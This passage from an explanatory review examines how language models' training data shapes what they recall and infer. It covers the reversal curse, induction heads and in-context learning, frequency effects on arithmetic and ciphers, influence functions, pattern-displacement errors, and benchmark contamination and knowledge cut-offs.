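Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Post-training may have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the base versions of Llama 1 had the same problem.

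Changing the training objective can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their results on reversal tasks. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because a few facts appear very often, while most appear rarely and may never appear in the other order.

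### Using a fact the model can recall

Even a simple question, such as whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, takes two hops. The model has to recall the month, which acts as the bridge, and then decide whether its number is even. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied such questions using biographies of 100,000 invented people. They trained models on everyone's biography and on questions about some of the people, then tested them on the others.

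Simple recall already depended on how the biographies were written. With one version of each biography, models answered only 9.7% of questions about individual facts. With five versions in different words and sentence orders, they answered 96.6%. The researchers then took models that could recall nearly all the birth months and university majors, and trained them to do something simple with these facts:

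| Task | People in the question training | Accuracy by guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 10,000 | 50% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Is the birth month even? | 50,000 | 50% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose major ranks higher? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The ranking was an arbitrary order of 100 majors. Training on examples with the fact written out did little for direct answers, raising their accuracy on the ranking task only to 55.0%. Allen-Zhu and Li call these limits fundamental, but the birth-month results suggest that a model can answer directly when the operation is easy and it has enough examples. Wang and colleagues' model also learned to compare facts directly, after much longer training with comparisons included from the start.

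GPT-4 failed in the same way on questions about real people. It correctly gave the birthdays of 99% of 4,779 people on Wikipedia, but when asked to say directly whether each was born in an even-numbered month, it was right 50.7% of the time. A later version of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) gives examples of similar failures in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B from October 2024, though these models are now two years old.

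### Why it helps to put the bridge in the text

Once a model has written "Ana's mother is Bea", Bea's name enters the network at the first layer like any other word, so the model can use the copy of Bea's birthplace that it learned from the original sentence and doesn't need to learn a second one. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites an analysis by Johnston and Belrose which found that answering without written steps often forces a model to "learn each fact twice".

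Putting both facts in the prompt also helps, because the model can take them from the text instead of finding them in its weights. Balesni and colleagues' models could then answer without writing any steps. They also succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document. Similarly, GPT-3 models reversed a statement correctly almost every time when the original was in the prompt.

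A model can fail to join facts when it has to search through a large number of them, even if it writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro about 28,000 facts and asked it to compare people's ages, which required finding two other people who linked them. Random guessing would score 33.3%, but the model scored 28.7% when answering directly and 11.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. It often concluded that the question had no definite answer. A small transformer trained on the facts for a very long time scored 99.3%.

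Written steps also have to come in a useful order. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, gave models a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and asked for the path to a particular endpoint. To choose the first step, the model has to look ahead to see which path leads there. After that, each step follows the only available link from the previous one. During training, the model always sees the correct previous steps, so it can predict the later ones without learning to find the endpoint. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that this leaves only one token in the answer to teach the model how to choose a path.

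The models fitted 200,000 training examples perfectly but chose the first step at random on new graphs, so with five paths to choose from, they were right about 20% of the time. When Bachmann and Nagarajan asked for the path backwards from the endpoint, every step had only one possible link to follow, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task.

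## How does a model use a concept it first meets in the prompt?

A prompt can introduce a new concept as well as new facts. For example, it can define "torvid", the invented word for numbers whose digits add up to seven. A model needs in-context learning to use such a word correctly, which means it learns a task or concept from the prompt without any change to its weights.

Only the prompt links "torvid" to its rule, so when the word comes up again, the network has to find the earlier passage and apply the rule to a different number.

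### Why ordinary text trains this skill

Many documents introduce something and then reuse it. A novel names a character in its first chapter, and a contract defines "the Supplier" in its opening clause. A model that ignores the first mention will predict the later ones badly, so reducing the loss requires using earlier text. Earlier text matters most for rare names, because the weights hold little or no information about them.

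Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, tested which features of the training data lead transformers to learn from context, using handwritten characters in place of words. Their transformers saw eight characters with labels and had to predict the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times with its label, so the model could also find the answer in the sequence. The test used characters absent from training, with labels assigned at random for each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the context.

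The models learned from context when many training sequences were bursty and the data contained many different characters, each rare. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning but made the models worse at remembering labels. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one within any sequence, also improved in-context learning. Similarly, a word like "bank" has several meanings but usually keeps one within a document.

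Large language models can both remember facts and learn from prompts. Chan and colleagues trained a model to do both by making the second most common character in the training data about half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. The model memorised labels for the common characters and used the context to label new ones, but it recalled labels for the rare training characters no better than chance. Recurrent networks of similar size did not learn from context when trained on the same data.

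Real text rarely contains neat lists of worked examples. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) propose that models learn from a looser pattern, in which two phrases in the same stretch of text follow a similar template. In one of their examples, a medical text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013".

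To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for one small step on the earlier phrase. They then measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token in the later phrase:

strength = log(probability after the step) − log(probability before it).

The pairs of parallel phrases the researchers found were 343 tokens apart on average. They replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued training GPT-2 on the altered text. The medium-sized model then scored 16.7 percentage points above chance on nine in-context tasks, compared with 34.9 points when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead. Across four model sizes, removing the parallels reduced accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for random replacement. Accuracy still fell by 38% when they left exact repetitions intact, so models learn from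 more than literal repeats.

After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the damaged models did about as well as the models trained on randomly damaged text, so they could do the tasks but had trouble working out from the prompt what the task was. The 51% figure probably overstates how much of the ability comes from parallel phrases, because the random tokens also taught the models that parallels are unreliable. The drop also shrank with model size, from about 70% for the smallest model to under 40% for the largest, which had only 1.6 billion weights.

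### The copying circuit

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit that can reuse a word the model has never seen before. It consists of two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. Suppose the tokeniser splits "torvid" into "tor" and "vid", and the model has just reached "tor" for the second time:

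1. In a lower layer, one head has already added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for the first "vid" therefore records that "tor" came before it.
2. In a higher layer, the induction head at the new "tor" searches for a position with that record and finds the first "vid".
3. The induction head copies "vid" forward, which raises its score as the next token.

In general, after a sequence A B … A, the circuit predicts B. This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. The circuit needs two layers because the induction head depends on records that the other head has written. One-layer models don't develop this circuit.

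Copying helps the model spell "torvid", but the model also has to retrieve and apply the rule. Olsson and colleagues suggest that similar heads can match the current passage to earlier ones that only resemble it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mainly correlational.

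Later experiments support a large role for these heads in some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off every induction head in models predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did much worse but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

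In-context learning doesn't always depend on copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) left selected tokens out of the training loss, which made the model much worse at repeating random sequences. The model still learned more abstract in-context tasks, without the sudden change in loss that occurred when an ordinary model learned them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to "function vector" heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task. These mostly sit slightly deeper in the network than induction heads, which copy earlier text. Induction heads therefore better explain how a model spells a new name correctly than how it applies the name's definition.

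The copying circuit, or induction head, also takes longer to form when the training context is longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer this time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

### Choosing between known tasks

A prompt may give examples without stating a rule, such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". The model could continue with her nationality or her profession, but the examples point to nationality. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this as a choice between patterns, or concepts, that the model learned in training. A biography, for example, tends to go from name to nationality to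 occupation, and recognising that pattern helps a model predict the rest of the document.

In their account, the model averages over the concepts it knows:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

Suppose a model knows only two tasks and starts with a probability of 0.9 for task A and 0.1 for task B. The first example is 20 times as likely under B as under A. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by how well that task explains the example, then divides by the total. The new probability of B is

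(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.69.

A second example of the same strength raises it to 0.98. The model has changed its predictions without changing its weights.

Now suppose the examples come from task C, which the model doesn't know. Each example has a probability of 0.001 under task A and 0.002 under task B, so both tasks explain it badly, but it is twice as likely under B.

| Examples seen | Probability of B when the task is B | Probability of B when the task is C |
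|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 5 | above 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.99 |

After ten examples, the learner is 99% sure of the wrong task. The probabilities of A and B must still sum to one, and more examples only make the learner more confident in its choice between them. The examples as a whole are extremely improbable under both tasks, which is a sign that neither may be right, but dividing by the total removes this information.

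Even a tiny starting probability for C would change this. If C began at 0.0001 and gave each example a probability of 0.5, it would reach 0.95 after two examples. A very rare task is therefore quite different from an absent one for this kind of learner.

Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prediction becomes as accurate as possible as examples accumulate. These include that the right concept belongs to the family the model learned, and that the examples give enough evidence to outweigh the unnatural joins between them. The joins are unnatural because ordinary biographies don't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". In their experiments, small models trained on artificial documents from five concepts did better when given more or longer examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts outside those five.

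### Tasks outside the training mixture

Researchers can test whether real transformers are restricted to the tasks they have seen more easily with numbers than with text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 examples of inputs and noisy outputs. They varied the number of different weight lists in training, then tested the models on new lists.

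A version with one weight, the slope of a line, shows the two ways a model might respond. Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, but the prompt gives the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line with slope 5. A Bayesian learner that considers only the training slopes will choose 3 with near certainty and predict 30 for an input of 10. Ridge regression instead allows any slope but favours smaller ones. With the noise level in the study, it calculates

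slope = Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25) = 25 / 5.25 = 4.76,

and predicts 47.6, close to the true value of 50.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the learner that considers only those tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the models more specialised if the number of tasks was below a threshold, which lay somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it brought them closer to ridge regression, and they solved new tasks almost as well as possible, although their training loss was higher than it would have been if they had specialised in the training tasks.

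The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each task, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. The model did generalise beyond the training mixture, but only to a limited extent, because the new tasks were also linear and came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to count the tasks in a body of text.

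*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) found much stricter limits in tests with different kinds of function. A transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves could identify which kind the examples came from, and it predicted well for both. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, its predictions were good if one of the two dominated and erratic if both contributed substantially.

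The same happened with unusual frequencies. Training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion training functions had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The models handled fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes. These results are consistent with the idea that a model selects between known tasks and fails when none of them fits. But the training data contained no sums of lines and waves, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after training on many other sums.

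### How far diversity can carry a model

The two results are compatible if generalisation depends on how the new tasks differ from the old. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) also used linear tasks but deliberately left part of the task space out of training. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, or equivalently a point on a sphere. The training tasks all lay within a certain angle of one fixed direction, a region called a cap.

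With caps up to about 120 degrees, the models did well only on tasks in or near the cap. With larger caps, they did about equally well on all tasks, even those almost directly opposite the cap's centre. A Bayesian learner whose prior covers only the cap can't do this, because it assigns zero probability to every task outside it.

A 120-degree cap covers about 94% of a ten-dimensional sphere, so the result is less dramatic than the angle suggests. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. The number of tasks mattered as well as their spread. With too few tasks, the models memorised them. With many tasks from a small cap, they could solve new tasks only from that cap, but they were more accurate than a general method when the prompt contained few examples.

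Goddard and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in what changes between training and test. In their experiment, fitting a linear function to the examples gives the right answer both inside and outside the cap. In the experiment with lines and waves, the correct method for getting from examples to answer also changes. They also discuss Hill and colleagues (2025), who found that transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to every training task. Diversity therefore seems to help when the training tasks together reveal a method that also works for the new ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this with a mathematical analysis in which diverse tasks let a model generalise to regions that had zero probability in training.

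Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, ask why a model would learn the general method when memorising gives a lower training loss. They treat training as a competition between a strategy that knows only the training tasks and one that allows for the whole family they came from. In simplified form, memorising wins when

training sequences × loss saved per sequence > extra complexity of memorising.

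Suppose memorising saves 0.01 per sequence but adds 1,000 in complexity. Its total saving outweighs the added complexity after 100,000 sequences. With twice as many tasks, the saving per sequence might halve and the added complexity double, so the switch to memorising would come after 400,000 sequences. In their experiments, too, the time before a model went back to memorising grew faster than the number of tasks.

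Their full formula, which has three adjustable numbers, predicted the outputs of small transformers almost perfectly throughout training, in regression and two other kinds of task. It also suggests that further training on the same limited set of tasks can undo some successes on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold in runs of 2 million steps, but much longer training might produce one.

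### Unclear examples and competing meanings

A single sentence that uses a new word can leave its meaning unclear, whereas a definition settles it, as with "torvid". *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a version of Llama 3 8B on the sentence "this food revitalizes the patient", with an invented word in place of "revitalizes". The model defined the word as "a type of food". After fine-tuning on learning words from examples, it gave the definition "to make something more intense or strong", which is much closer to "revitalizes".

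Familiar words and objects pose a different problem, because the evidence in the prompt has to outweigh what the model already learned about them. In the Bayesian account, that earlier learning gives the old meaning a high starting probability. If that probability is 0.999, one example that favours the new meaning by 20 to 1 raises the new meaning's probability to only 0.02. A second such example raises it to 0.29, and a third to 0.89.

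In experiments, a model's prior knowledge can interfere with its use of a new concept. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) taught invented names for objects to models that process both images and text. The models used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for objects that already had ordinary names. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on recent Korean words, and seeing a word in use raised accuracy by 13 to 21 percentage points, depending on the subject area. But when asked to identify how a familiar word had been formed, a model could keep its existing analysis even after it saw the correct definition. Prior knowledge may interfere in a similar way when a prompt resembles a famous problem.

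### Training a new token for a skill

Some words already work as short names for procedures. In *Skill Neologisms*, several open models had to work out an operation on pairs of bits from three examples. The operation was either XOR, which gives 1 when the bits differ, or XNOR, which gives 1 when they match. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt helped more than adding a full description, while neither the word "XNOR" nor its description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had probably learned to connect it with the procedure.

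The study then created such words deliberately by adding new tokens to a model's vocabulary and training only their vectors. This differs from defining "torvid" in a prompt because the model learns the new skill from thousands of training examples. Once trained, though, the token can be used in any prompt like an ordinary word.

The main test used a small model that could already perform operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each. The researchers taught it two new skills. The first moved every digit one place to the right and the last digit to the front, so 613 became 361. The second replaced odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. They trained each new skill in combination with most of the old ones, then tested it with an old skill they had left out of those combinations. Average accuracy was 72% for the shifting skill and 85% for the replacement skill. When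 the training examples showed each new skill only on its own, accuracy was 46% for shifting and 36% for replacement.

The model could also use the two new skills together, although the researchers had trained them separately. This worked better than putting up to 100 examples of each skill in the prompt, but the model had only half a billion weights, so we can't conclude much from the comparison about in-context learning in larger models. The method also worked with Llama 3.2 3B on two kinds of logical argument. The model learned a token for each from 300 examples, and could then usually write a short text that used both.

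When a skill had more than about 20 token vectors, accuracy stayed high on familiar combinations but fell on combinations with the held-back skill, probably because the extra capacity made it easier to overfit the training combinations. *Skill Neologisms* also cites earlier work showing that trained tokens can teach a model a new task only if its weights already contain the circuits the task needs.

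## How closely do the successes and errors of real models follow their training data?

Most of the experiments so far used small models and training data that researchers designed. Large models learn from web text instead, and some developers publish it. Researchers can then count how often the text contains a fact, a number or a kind of task, and compare the counts with what the model gets right.

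### Facts and the documents that mention them

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant training documents. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Smaller models were less accurate but showed the same trend.

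The counts are rough, because only 33% of the 300 documents that the researchers read contained the answer, and another 27% contained something relevant. The questions with the fewest documents might also be harder. People did best on those questions, but they had the relevant text in front of them, so their results are weak evidence of how hard the facts are to learn.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then retrained it without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents, but barely changed on questions with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. So the documents cause much of the accuracy, although deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence, for example, also removes a lot of other information about them.

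Some correct answers don't need such a page. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews later retraining experiments, in which removing or anonymising mentions of a person or place generally stopped models from learning facts about them. But Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts even when no training text matched both names. They attributed this to common answers being good guesses and to transfer from related facts. For example, a model might correctly guess that someone with a Polish name was born in Warsaw, but the same guess would be a hallucination if the person was born in Kraków.

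Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. The estimate assumed no change in data or training methods, and both have changed a great deal since. But rare facts are still a weak point. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that larger scale has improved average performance while failures on infrequent knowledge persist. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B wrote short biographies, and a substantially smaller share of its claims was correct for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones.

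### Common numbers and likely sentences

Frequency also predicts accuracy on tasks that a model could solve by following a rule. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and a public training corpus, on arithmetic. The model was more than 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 appears more often in the corpus. The researchers then compared questions containing the most frequent tenth of numbers with questions containing the least frequent tenth. For unit conversions, they counted how often the number appeared near the unit.

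| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Gap between frequent and infrequent numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 16 | 100% | 0 points |

Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers disappeared once the model could do this reliably. Even the infrequent numbers appeared millions of times in the corpus, so GPT-J had enough examples of each number but lacked a method of multiplication that worked equally well for all of them.

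Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused these gaps. Common numbers include small and round ones, such as 10 and 20, which are also easier to multiply. A correlation can't separate the two explanations, or show whether the model had memorised particular sums or had learned a general method that worked better for some numbers. To answer such questions, researchers need to vary frequency while keeping difficulty the same.

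A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is commonly used to hide spoilers and puzzle answers online, and web text contains it over 100 times as often as a shift of 12, although the two are equally complex. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but incorrectly gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" for the shift-12 version.

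This wrong answer is good English, as is typical of such errors. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. Each task uses the same rule for likely and unlikely answers, so the probability of the answer shouldn't matter.

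A sentence's frequency in ordinary text can matter if the model's application of the rule is uncertain. Suppose its decoding favours the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the correct sentence then gets a probability of 20/120, or 17%. If decoding instead favours the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, the probability rises to 99%. Better decoding therefore reduces the effect of frequency, but the model still favours likely text.

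How common a task or text is also affects o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before it answers. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that, unlike earlier models, o1-preview did about as well on rare versions of five tasks as on common ones. But it did worse on the rare versions when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It made acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, the rarer version of the task.

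The model is now more than two years old, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a model with a perfect score on easy questions can still exhibit a frequency effect on harder ones.

### Tracing an answer back to its documents

To find out which documents a model relied on for an answer, researchers could retrain it without each document in turn and see how the answer changed. With millions of documents this is impossible, so they estimate the result using influence functions:

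influence = ∇L(answer) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(document).

Each ∇L is a gradient, which lists how much the loss on that text would change with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also made the answer more probable, just as training on "the cat dozed" raised the probability of "dozed" after "dog". H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse scales down weight changes that would quickly make the model worse on its other training text.

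In a model with two weights, and without the correction, a document with the gradient (3, 0) has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 on an answer with the gradient (2, 1). A document with the gradient (−1, 0) has an influence of −2, so it made the answer less probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data by their influence on each answer:

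| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a document showing the method in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain documents with the result of a step, but they ranked below the top 500. The highly ranked documents for slope questions included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice question about the slope formula. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap.

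This contrast helps explain why the same model can solve new problems and get obscure facts wrong. Every page that calculates a slope uses the same formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so the model can learn it from all of them and use it on points that no page contains. One of the factual questions asked when the Beinecke Library opened. As with Kalai's birthday, a model can learn from related pages only what a plausible answer looks like. If few pages give the right year, the model gets far more training in producing a plausible answer than in producing the correct one. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for facts that appear only once.

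The contrast is only a tendency, since even for factual questions the most influential documents often lacked the answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) describes later work in which influential documents supported a factual answer without stating it, by teaching the model about the people, places or relations involved. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. Documents outside it could have mattered more for the mathematical answers, though Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the ones they found were so clearly relevant. They also left out the models' post-training data and the attention layers, and they used only easy mathematics.

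Influence functions are also imperfect. Sindlinger and colleagues tested them by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When only the full model learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether the influence scores identified the removed sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not contain the fact or pattern. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that gradient methods are better than keyword search at finding the source of a fact on some benchmarks and worse on others.

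Experiments that change the training data avoid this problem, and several support the idea that models reuse what they learn from related text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, rule-based data before ordinary text, code or mathematics, and found that this improved what they learned afterwards. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Misra and Mahowald (2024) in which models trained on text without phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned the construction from related ones. But in another study they cite, by Oba and colleagues (2024), models failed to learn how to use invented words from indirect evidence, so transfer from related text is unreliable.

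Fully open models make it much simpler to trace some outputs to training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes OLMoTrace, a tool that finds exact matches between a model's output and its training data. In one Chinese output, it matched a passage about a little princess and her fox to the pretraining corpus, and a description of someone's reading habits to the post-training data. Such matches show where the wording occurs, but the model might have produced the same words without that document.

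### When a familiar pattern displaces the question

A model may have all the information it needs and still answer a more familiar question than the one it was asked. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which is sensible for most short trips, but the person needs to bring the car to have it washed.

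Hu and colleagues explain this as a competition between two patterns from the training data. One links short distances with walking, and the other links car washes with cars. If the first is much more common, it can outweigh the second. Their theorem assumes that the prompt's details don't shift the balance between the two patterns, so it describes what happens when the more common pattern wins but can't predict when a prompt will be clear enough to prevent this.

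To test the idea, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both, plus one fact that rules out one of them, and the model has to choose the other. They also asked the model separately about the deciding fact for each scientist.

| Model | Errors, low reasoning effort | Errors, high reasoning effort | Share of errors where the model knew both facts (low / high) |
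|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55% / 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 61% / 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 58% / 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 78% / 80% |

For DeepSeek, "low" means the version without reasoning. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the other models' rates.

Many of the errors were therefore not due to missing knowledge. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, there were no errors in six of the eight settings, and the error rate in the worst was 3.4%. But this doesn't show that a familiar pattern caused the original errors. Given only the names, the model had to retrieve a stored fact about each person and compare the two, and models often fail at this even when no misleading pattern is present.

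Fame doesn't explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of questions, and every model did better on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading patterns are more specific, such as a strong link between a person and a prize. They had no access to the models' training data, so they could not measure how common these links were.

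Their 500 everyday questions are better evidence of displacement, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. At least one model chose walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some questions are less clear-cut, such as whether to speak to a lighting operator during a show or send a message, so a few of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable.

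Ambiguity of this kind strongly affected one of the best-known results in this area. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, which changed the names and numbers in school-level word problems. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and fell when the numbers changed. The biggest drop, up to 65 percentage points, came from adding a detail meant to be irrelevant, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

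A re-test in March 2026 reached a different conclusion. Apple had not released its problems with added details, so the re-test used Claude Opus 4.6 to write details for 945 problems and GPT-5.5 to check whether each detail was irrelevant. Before this filtering, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. But only 117 details passed the check. Many of the others could reasonably change the answer, such as a second price for the same item. On the 117 problems that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most about 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss.

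The re-test used a version of GPT-4o from the time of the original study, so later improvements can't explain that model's result. Much of the original drop probably came from models assuming a detail was relevant because the problem included it. The new details may have been easier to ignore than Apple's, and a different checker kept 36% of them instead of 12%. But the accuracy drop was close to zero with either checker. The re-test doesn't show how these models handle harder mathematics, but the original result is no longer good evidence that irrelevant details lead them to wrong answers.

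### Events after the cut-off and contaminated tests

All of these comparisons assume that researchers know what is in a model's training data. If a test question or a close copy is in that data, the test is contaminated, and a correct answer may come from memory. Searching for identical wording misses rephrased copies, which can also raise scores. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. Because most developers keep their data secret, the paper had to estimate exposure from a public corpus, and it therefore describes its findings as associations.

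One way round this is to compare a model's answers about events before and after its cut-off, the date its training data ends. The model can't have read about later events, so the cut-off creates a natural experiment. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the quality of answers. Grok-4, for example, averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to November 2024, and its scores dropped sharply for later ones. Its developer, xAI, gives the same month as the cut-off.

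Models responded very differently after the drop, although the prompt told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of questions about events after December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B's drop came in September 2023. Its average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, but it declined only 32% of questions about later events, so it often gave wrong answers instead. The models were also unreliable about their own cut-offs, and Grok-4 gave a date a year too early.

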